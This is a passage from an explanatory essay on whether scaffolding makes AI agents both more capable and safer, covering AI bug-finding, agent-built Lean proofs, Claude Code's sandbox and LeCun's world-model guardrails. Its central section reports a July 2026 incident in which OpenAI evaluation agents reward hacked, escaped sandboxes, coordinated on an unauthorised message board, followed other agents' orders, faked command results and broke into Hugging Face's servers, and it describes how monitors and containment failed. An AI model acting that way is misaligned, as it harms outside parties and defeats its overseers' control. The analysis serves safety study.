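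Other AI tools had also searched curl thoroughly before Mythos did. Over the previous eight to ten months, their reports had led to 200 to 300 fixes, including about a dozen or more vulnerabilities. The two projects also count bugs differently. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it causes certain memory errors, without checking that an attacker could use it, while curl's team decides case by case whether a flaw endangers users. Mozilla must also have used far more computation.

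Mozilla's figures suggest that the model mattered a great deal. Besides the 271, another 111 of April's 423 fixes came from Mozilla's staff and systems. Roughly a third of those 111 came from the same pipeline running Mythos, and another third from the pipeline running other models. Mythos therefore accounts for about 310 bugs and the other models for about 37. Mozilla may have run Mythos more, so this is not a controlled comparison either, but it is closer to one than the comparison between Firefox and curl.

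### A second scan of curl, with test cases

In November 2026, OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Each did come with a reproducer, a test that triggers the problem. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports what the maintainers decided about them.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
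| Wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only 11% were the kind of problem the scanner reported. A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but whether the misbehaviour matters depends on how people use the program and what an attacker could gain. Only one finding was simply wrong, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

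The scan also made the maintainers the bottleneck. When Stenberg wrote, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and he was considering leaving the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

### How a proof checker accepts or rejects a step

In mathematics, a test can cover nearly everything a user wants from the output. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step of the proof follows from a definition, a basic rule of logic or a theorem already proved.

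Suppose a file defines a number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. A proof that 6 is even has to supply k. If it supplies 3, Lean calculates 3 + 3, gets 6 and accepts the proof. If it supplies 4, Lean gets 8 and rejects the proof. A later proof can use the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, but it must supply proofs that both numbers are even. If either is missing, Lean rejects the step, even if a mathematician would find it obvious.

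Lean also lets authors leave gaps on purpose, either by writing "sorry" in place of a proof or by declaring an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, used an axiom in place of any missing proof, which let him state a famous theorem in Lean without proving it there. A careful user therefore has Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three.

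### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer had found a serious gap in his earlier version. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of that proof into Lean, writing about 13 million lines of code in 11 days.

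The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents started well but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University that divides a large theorem into "cards". Each card holds one statement, and the platform records which other cards the statement's proof relies on. An agent can prove a card by assuming the statements its proof relies on, even if nobody has proved those yet, so many agents can work at once.

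When a statement is false, Lean only rejects each attempted proof, so an agent may keep trying to prove it for days. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes one false statement that an agent had approved on the last day. A second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. These reviews saved time, but the correctness of the final proof did not depend on them.

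People wrote the one-line theorem statement and occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular part soon, but they wrote none of the proof. The agents did build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people had written in Lean, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects on the same theorem.

Prove2Me had checked each card separately, so the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems as a single project, set to fail if the result used any axiom beyond the usual three or contained a "sorry". A separate tool confirmed that the theorem was the intended one, and a second kernel, written independently in another language, accepted the whole proof.

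Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled the code and ran the comparison tool himself. In his Xena post *FLT* (2026), he points out that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from the proof about the theorem, which they already believed. He thinks it shows how much of the existing literature machines can now check.

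### The same theorem in 28.7 hours

Anthropic soon repeated the work with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. These agents had a shared database and Git, a tool for tracking code changes, but not Prove2Me. They finished in 28.7 hours and used about a third as many output tokens, according to ixbt.com's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026).

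One agent led the other 999. Within ten minutes, it had set up database tables for assigning tasks, sharing plans and recording finished work. It first gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 agents. About half an hour in, it postponed 47 statements that the groups considered too hard and moved nearly all the agents to the remaining ten, which they proved in about 70 minutes. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had estimated the chance of proving it at under 1%. About 750 agents split it into 2,418 smaller tasks and proved it 18 minutes before the end.

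Here the agents built for themselves the coordination that Prove2Me had supplied, much as models have learned to do other work that once needed a scaffold. The newer model does not fully explain the faster time, because there were also far more agents, and Anthropic gave them the 60 statements to prove, the definitions, and 47 proved lemmas from the first run. As in that run, a result counted only when the Lean checker accepted it.

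### A 7,654-page reference work in Lean

Axiom Math's agents worked on a library of results instead of a single theorem. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, they translated the roughly 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project into about 16 million lines of Lean. The Stacks Project is an open-source reference work on algebra, geometry and number theory that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Its theorems build on one another, so the definitions had to stay consistent throughout.

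Axiom's staff set up a loose hierarchy, and agents found tasks within it that they could do in parallel. One of the company's Lean experts also taught the agents what good formal mathematics looks like. A proof checker does not judge this, because it accepts any correct proof, however ugly.

The classification of finite simple groups, which van Doorn stated in Lean without a proof, is hard even to state correctly. These groups are the basic components of all finite symmetries, roughly as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The theorem lists every one of them, and the human proof runs to 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. A reader can confirm in a minute that a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is right, because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. The classification is much harder to check because its statement needs correct definitions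 of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If a definition leaves a group out, the theorem becomes false and a sound checker will never accept a proof. If a definition is too broad, the theorem becomes easier to prove but weaker than intended. Lean would accept a proof of the weaker theorem, and only someone who read the definitions closely would notice the error.

### Why one component makes the output both usable and trustworthy

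Let p be the chance that a model's output is correct, s the chance that the test accepts a correct output, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among the outputs that pass, the share that are correct is

R = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The next table compares a weak model that is right 1% of the time with a strong one that is right 50% of the time. All the values are invented, and s is set at 90%.

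| Wrong outputs that pass (f) | Accepted outputs that are correct, weak model | Accepted outputs that are correct, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 90% |
| 1% | 48% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If the test is perfect, users can trust any answer that passes without having to trust the model. The scaffold can discard failures and try again, which makes even an unreliable model useful. The choice of model then affects only the number of attempts, with the weak model needing about 111 for each correct answer that passes and the strong one about 2. How far users can trust a result depends mainly on the model when the test is poor.

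Checking matters most when the work has many parts that depend on one another. If each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof had a 99.9% chance of being right, independent of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1 in 7 trillion. Checking each part as it is written lets agents build on one another's work without inheriting mistakes.

In these cases, the scaffolding claim holds, and the same engineering makes an agent more capable and its output safer to use. But this is true only if f stays close to zero. Suppose a statement is false, so that no correct proof exists, and the checker wrongly accepts one attempt in 1,000. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that the checker has accepted at least one false proof is 63%. A model that looks for flaws in the checker, like the reward-hacking models described earlier, could find one much sooner.

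### Where the test fails

Even proof checkers have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean can calculate a result with its ordinary evaluator or with faster compiled code, and the two disagreed on one obscure text operation. The ordinary evaluator returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Combining these results "proved" that the empty text and the original were equal. Lean can derive anything from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

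The kernel itself was sound, and the trick was visible in the list of axioms, which contained a fourth one for trusting the compiled code. Anthropic's final build would have rejected such a proof. A fault in the kernel is more serious, because the list of axioms may look normal. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a kernel bug in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem. A second, independent kernel protects well against this, as long as the two don't share a bug.

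A sound checker can still confirm the wrong theorem. The Fermat proof contains theorems named after Wiles, Ribet and others, but they cover only the cases the argument needs. This doesn't affect the final result, because its statement doesn't mention them. But someone who mistook one of them for the general theorem would have a valid proof of a weaker result than they thought. Anthropic's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

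Most work has no test this good. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports another demonstration of Fable 5.2, in which more than 1,000 agents spent eight days building a prototype operating system that starts on a laptop and has a login screen. A person can quickly check that those features work by starting the system and logging in, but this does not show that the login screen would keep out an intruder. For a business plan or a medical recommendation, the real test may come months later, when it is too late to discard the output and try again. A scaffold can ask a second model to review such work, but that model may make the same mistakes as the first.

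Mozilla's kind of test works equally well for an attacker. If a page reliably triggers a memory error, Mozilla can use it to find what to fix, but a criminal can also use it as the starting point for an attack. Mozilla had an advantage because it could search its code with Mythos before the model was widely available, and because it had enough people to fix what it found.

Finally, these tests check the product, not how the agents behaved while making it. Lean would accept a correct proof even if the agent had broken into another company's computer and copied it.

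## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, and what keeps deployed agents safe

A proof checker tests what an agent produces. Other parts of the scaffold, including permission rules, limits on network access, and monitoring, have to control what the agent does as it works. One such control in Claude Code made the agent more convenient to use and, by design, safer. In July 2026, similar controls failed at OpenAI, and hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems.

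### Fewer interruptions inside a sandbox

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes an alternative, a sandbox in which the agent can work without asking for permission. The agent can change files only in the current project folder and can connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits on the agent and on any program it starts. If the agent tries to exceed them, the user gets a permission request. The sandbox needs both limits because without the network limit the agent could send private files to a stranger, and without the file limit it could change the sandbox itself.

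In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%, which gives people more reason to read the ones that remain. This is the most convincing evidence for the scaffolding claim, since the same feature saves time and limits the damage an agent can do.

But the 84% measures only the drop in requests. Anthropic did not report how often agents attempted something dangerous, how many attempts the sandbox stopped, or whether any agent got out. If users approve 93 of every 100 requests, and sandboxing removes the 7 they would decline at the same rate as the rest, about 6 of those 7 actions now go ahead without the user being asked. The user then depends on the sandbox to make them harmless.

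Anthropic designed the sandbox mainly to protect against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A capable model that searches for a way out on its own is a harder test of the sandbox. Anthropic later wrote that containment was also where many of its most surprising security failures had occurred.

### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The company ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But they all installed software packages from the same internal service.

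The two detailed accounts of the break-in both appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises at its invitation. They drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. This was too much to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these copies made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, so the report's counts are approximate.

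The trouble began in training two months earlier. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own notes. Two weeks later, agents used the same service to reach the internet.

An internal OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. The company blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

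By the next day, agents had set up a new message board, and roughly 1,200 of them used it over the following days. On 10 July one agent found login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents broke in on 11 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other internal data.

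OpenAI did not stop the attack because it did not know about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert that day led to a proper investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

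### Cheating on a test that many agents could not pass

In an ExploitGym task, the agent has to use one particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not let anyone reach the flag. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

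Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without using the flaw. Submitting that flag would have earned a full score, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the instructions said that other approaches would fail, and agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on how the agent got the flag. They spent the next several days trying to find out how this check worked and how to get past it, although OpenAI had never switched it on.

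Wijk and colleagues used analysis agents to look for the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computers for general use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
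| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions was the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on finding solutions. The two motives overlap, and nobody checked the classifications closely, so the disagreement matters little. In both accounts, the agents were reward hacking on a scale that METR had not seen in 2025, when models cheated one at a time.

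Mozilla's tests and the Lean proof checker made agents' work trustworthy because agents could pass them honestly. The impossible ExploitGym tasks had no honest solution, and the agents behaved worse because they expected a stricter check. Simply submitting the reverse-engineered flag would also have been cheating, but it would not have harmed anyone outside OpenAI. The Fermat project reduced the number of impossible tasks by checking most statements in advance.

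### Which premises failed

Large groups of agents can do excellent work, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. The ExploitGym agents organised themselves in much the same way. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, others specialised, and agents near the end of their budgets passed on their notes. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, even if it had run for a very long time.

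OpenAI had wanted the qualities that made this possible. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it had trained this model to advance persistence and collaboration between agents. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages began as a generalisation from that training. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board. The same engineering made these agents both useful and dangerous, which contradicts the simplest version of the scaffolding claim.

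Christiano's premise that people can read what a scaffolded agent is doing held up surprisingly well. The agents described their cheating openly in their reasoning and wrote their messages in terse but readable English. The failure was that no monitor was reading the reasoning in these tests. Some of the other records were less reliable, since at least 96 of the transcripts contained faked command results. These all appear to have been small trials, and the agents meant them to fool the scorer rather than people.

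Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's premise about plain-language goals held up less well. The instructions were clear, and the agents understood them. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Some agents refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it judged this manipulative. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a person, and none tried to.

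A person can correct an agent by editing its goal only if its goals come from that person. The scaffold treated each agent as a separate worker with a single task from OpenAI, but on the message board agents also took goals from one another. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead as though it had permission after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

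Choosing a smaller model might not have helped. The internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which is comparable in scale, accounted for only about 5%. That suggests the difference came from training, but OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched. If it launched far more copies of the internal model, each copy may have been no more likely to take part than a copy of Sol.

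### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI locked away the research model, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring automated monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. New training is supposed to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

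OpenAI's technical report also describes tighter containment. High-risk code from models has to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network limits. The code is not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cached service that certain jobs need. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test the containment regularly, and others that let staff find and stop evaluations quickly.

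OpenAI names missing safeguards as one cause of the incident. Defenders of scaffolding can go further and argue that the agents had a bad scaffold, and that better engineering would have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI's own account gives them plenty of support. The company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It already monitored the reasoning of most agents its programmers used, but not of the agents in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its products, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Staff had also missed or misjudged warnings for six weeks. Many security professionals would recognise this as an ordinary failure of monitoring and response,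 and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) presents it that way.

The claim about monitoring is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so it is partly testing them on the case they were adjusted to catch. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff investigated one and let the run continue. OpenAI's earlier repairs, on 5 and 6 July, blocked only the known routes to the internet, and agents reached it by another route on 8 July.

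The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly mundane. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's review of the model's training. Attempts to probe off-limits systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs on a hidden copy. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward.

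Bad engineering contributed here too, since a better-built task would not have rewarded the agent for copying. But by July the habit was in the model's weights, so a new sandbox would not have removed it. An engineer who fixes the scaffold after that has to stop a model that has already practised getting around scaffolds.

Better engineering would probably have stopped this attack. That supports only part of the scaffolding claim, because the missing protections were not the parts of the scaffold that made the agents useful. OpenAI left them out of its tests to get a better measurement, whereas developers have a reason to use Claude Code's sandbox because it saves them time. OpenAI says that putting stronger protections in place has caused significant costs and delays.

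### Where measured safety gains come from

After the incident, OpenAI built a safety test that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise computer systems outside its task. Putting the model in a production scaffold, with the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, reduced the rate by a factor of more than 100.

The result is also preliminary. OpenAI wrote that the rate "can" drop this much, which may describe the best result rather than the average, and it published neither rate. It did not report how much of the reduction came from the instructions, or whether the agents still solved as many tasks. Its accounts differ on whether the result came from ChatGPT's scaffold or Codex's. Wijk and colleagues could not check the result because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

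Even a reduction of this size might not be enough for a very large group of agents. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 agents run at once and each has a 1 in 500 chance of starting a forbidden message board. About 40 would start one. If a better scaffold cuts the chance to 1 in 50,000, the chance that at least one agent starts a board is still 33%, and others can then find it. The better scaffold would presumably also make the others less likely to join, but safety figures for single agents don't measure how this behavior spreads between agents.

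OpenAI also hopes to make the model itself safer through its new training, in which graders look at how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. OpenAI's August accounts include no comparable figure for the effect of this training.

A two-by-two test could measure both effects. It would run models from before and after the new training, each in a bare scaffold and a production one, and record harmful actions and completed tasks. If the newly trained model behaved well even in the bare scaffold, a forgotten safeguard would matter less.

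The result would still depend on the test's design. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's reminder that a model described as "safer than its predecessor" is one that scored better on tests someone built. The company also warns that seemingly minor choices, such as how a test arranges its answer options, can change the results.

Safeguards sometimes lapse unnoticed. A commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of its filters for chemical and biological risks. In the same report, the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

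METR reviewed that second rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but it attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

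If METR is right, much of today's safety comes from the limits of the models' abilities. Training or scaffolding that makes agents more capable reduces that protection, so safeguards have to improve to keep the risk from rising.

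## LeCun's proposal for machines that plan with a learned world model

OpenAI's model had a tendency, encoded in its weights, to get around the sandboxes and monitors outside it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build penalties for harm into how a machine chooses its actions. He set out this design, the basis of the world-model claim, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022).

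### How the planner chooses an action

An encoder turns the readings from cameras and other sensors into a state, a long list of numbers that summarises the situation. The world model, called the predictor, then predicts the sequence of states that a proposed series of actions would produce, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. A cost function scores the sequence, and the planner adjusts the actions to lower the score. The machine carries out only the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the machine learns the predictor and part of the cost from data.

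In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun divided the cost in two. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way. In symbols, the planner looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise

C_task(s_T) + Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ(sₜ), with s₀ = Enc(x) and sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Here x is the observation, sₜ is the state after t steps, and T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Each Gᵢ is a guardrail cost and wᵢ is its weight.

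Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital delivery robot is six metres from its destination, moves one metre per step and plans six steps ahead. Its task cost is the distance left at the end of the plan, in metres. A guardrail cost adds 100 for every step on which the robot predicts it will be within a metre of a person.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down the corridor, brushing past a patient | 0 | 100 | 100 |
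| Detour through a side passage | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay still | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The robot takes the detour and arrives two steps later. The guardrail has to cover the whole route, because by the end of the straight plan the robot has already passed the patient and its final state looks harmless. The penalty also has to be large enough, because if it were 1 instead of 100, the straight plan would have a total cost of 1 and the robot would choose it.

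### Why LeCun calls this control by design

LeCun wants systems that are controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning". A fine-tuned language model tends to behave well, but it may not when given an unusual prompt. A planner includes the penalty for violating a guardrail in the calculation that selects its action, so adding a guardrail changes its next decision without any retraining.

The 2022 paper calls the built-in part of the cost the "intrinsic cost" and specifies that neither learning nor outsiders can change it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the machine and violations of hard-coded rules as examples of what this cost would measure. Training could not gradually weaken such a rule in the way it apparently weakened the restraint of OpenAI's research model.

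Two features of the 2022 design weaken this guarantee. First, a module called the configurator sets the weights on the built-in costs so that the machine can focus on different subgoals at different times. If it can also lower the weight on a guardrail, keeping the guardrail's formula fixed gives little protection. Second, because planning is slow, the design has a fast mode in which a policy trained to imitate the planner's choices goes straight from state to action without using the predictor or the cost. The guardrail then works only through the examples the policy learned from, so control again depends on training.

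LeCun also had a mathematical argument that language models cannot be controlled. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 37% for e = 0.1% and n = 1,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Coding agents constantly recover from errors by running tests and reading the error messages. In the same lecture, LeCun listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models are not good for, but agents have since written a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His case against the abilities of language models now looks weak, but his argument for putting penalties inside the planner doesn't depend on it.

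### Predicting text and predicting the result of an action

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, LeCun distinguishes predicting what will happen next from predicting what will happen if someone intervenes. A planner needs the second kind of prediction to compare actions it has not taken. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions and that this might be dangerous. The first claim is disputable, since some theorems imply that any sufficiently competent agent must have learned a world model.

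Video is also harder to predict than text. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the encoder's summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself. The summary can keep the path of a moving object and leave out the position of every leaf on a tree. The main danger in training is collapse, in which the encoder produces the same numbers for every input, making prediction easy but useless.

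LeCun calls a model causal if it predicts the next state from the current state and an action. But such a model can still make wrong predictions when a planner chooses the action, because robot data can mislead it in the same way as the drug records described earlier. Suppose the people operating a robot arm move it slowly whenever they know an object is slippery, and the camera cannot show slipperiness. Their recordings will contain more drops after slow movements. A model trained on these recordings may correctly predict what happens when the operators slow down, but wrongly predict that a planner could prevent drops by moving the arm faster.

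The model has learned P(s′ | s, a), the chance of the next state s′ in recorded cases where someone chose action a in state s. The planner needs P(s′ | s, do(a)), the chance of s′ when the planner imposes a. The two are equal if s includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result, or if the actions were chosen at random. The recordings must also cover the actions and situations the planner will consider.

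### V-JEPA 2 and its 62 hours of robot data

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this design on real robot arms. LeCun, then at Meta, was a co-author. The researchers first took more than a million hours of internet video, hid patches of each clip, and trained an encoder and predictor to predict the encoder's summary of the missing parts. This stage used no data on a robot's actions, so it could not teach the model what those actions would cause.

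The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and were not labeled by task or success. The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the data, giving the robot a picture of the goal. The planner searched for movements whose predicted result was closest to that picture in the encoder's representation. It tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took about 16 seconds per action. Cosmos, a model that predicts video, needed four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates and did no better on any task.

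The next table compares V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
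| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These estimates are rough, because with 20 attempts, a score of 65% could plausibly reflect a true success rate from 43% to 82%. But the results show that the model learned something causal. A planner intervenes every time it acts, so a model that had learned only the operators' habits would have guided it badly.

The causal knowledge was still limited. In one test of a single movement, the action with the best predicted outcome pointed in the right direction but covered only about half the correct distance. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. Planning the whole task from the final picture alone would have been harder, because as the number of steps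 increases, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

### More data, larger models and longer plans

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate pictures. Its models, also built at Meta, had up to 8 billion parameters and trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, over 100 times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2 used. Given only the final picture, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting, and 27% at picking up and placing an object. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 60%, 30% and 21%, respectively.

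π₀.₅, an existing policy that follows written instructions, did better at pick-and-place, with a 53% success rate, but never succeeded at lifting. This is not a controlled comparison, because π₀.₅ had different training and received text instead of a picture. Still, the results show that planning with a world model has no clear lead in capability yet, even on simple table-top tasks.

In RoboJEPA's simulated tests, models learned to position the arm with around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, to get around an obstacle with around 10²¹, and to push an object towards a target with around 10²². Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error was already close to the lowest level their data allowed, so further progress would probably need more varied data as well as larger models.

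Planners can fail even when their world model predicts perfectly. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar tested planners that looked five steps ahead on 16 simulated tasks. When they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, the planners succeeded 92% of the time with the target five steps away and 41% with it twenty steps away. With the learned model, they succeeded 40% of the time at the longer distance, so prediction errors were not the main problem there.

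The problem was the planner's cost function, which measured how close the imagined states came to the target. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target to get into position, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead will score that move badly. For distant goals, planning all the way to the goal raised success from 30% to 47%, and using nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which it could reliably rank actions.

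This limit also affects safety, because a guardrail cost can penalise only the states the planner predicts. If the planner predicts only five steps ahead, it cannot rule out an action whose harm appears on step twenty.

Newer designs are improving quickly. *LeWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 89.7% on tasks that involve contact with objects and 46.2% on longer tasks, up from 28.6% and 10.9% for earlier JEPA planners. It trains a policy and a world model together, and the policy can either control the robot directly or suggest actions for the world model to evaluate. A guardrail cost can reject an action only when the world model evaluates it.

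V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA minimised only the distance to a goal image, with no guardrail objective. Their results are evidence that robots can plan with a learned world model, but they do not test the safety part of LeCun's claim.

### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. The company aims to build systems that are "controllable and safe", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

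LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that the company launched without a product or a research result of its own. The closest thing to one was VL-JEPA, which LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published in December 2025. It is a model for images and language, not a robot planner. With 1.6 billion parameters, it roughly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images and needed about a third as many decoding operations.

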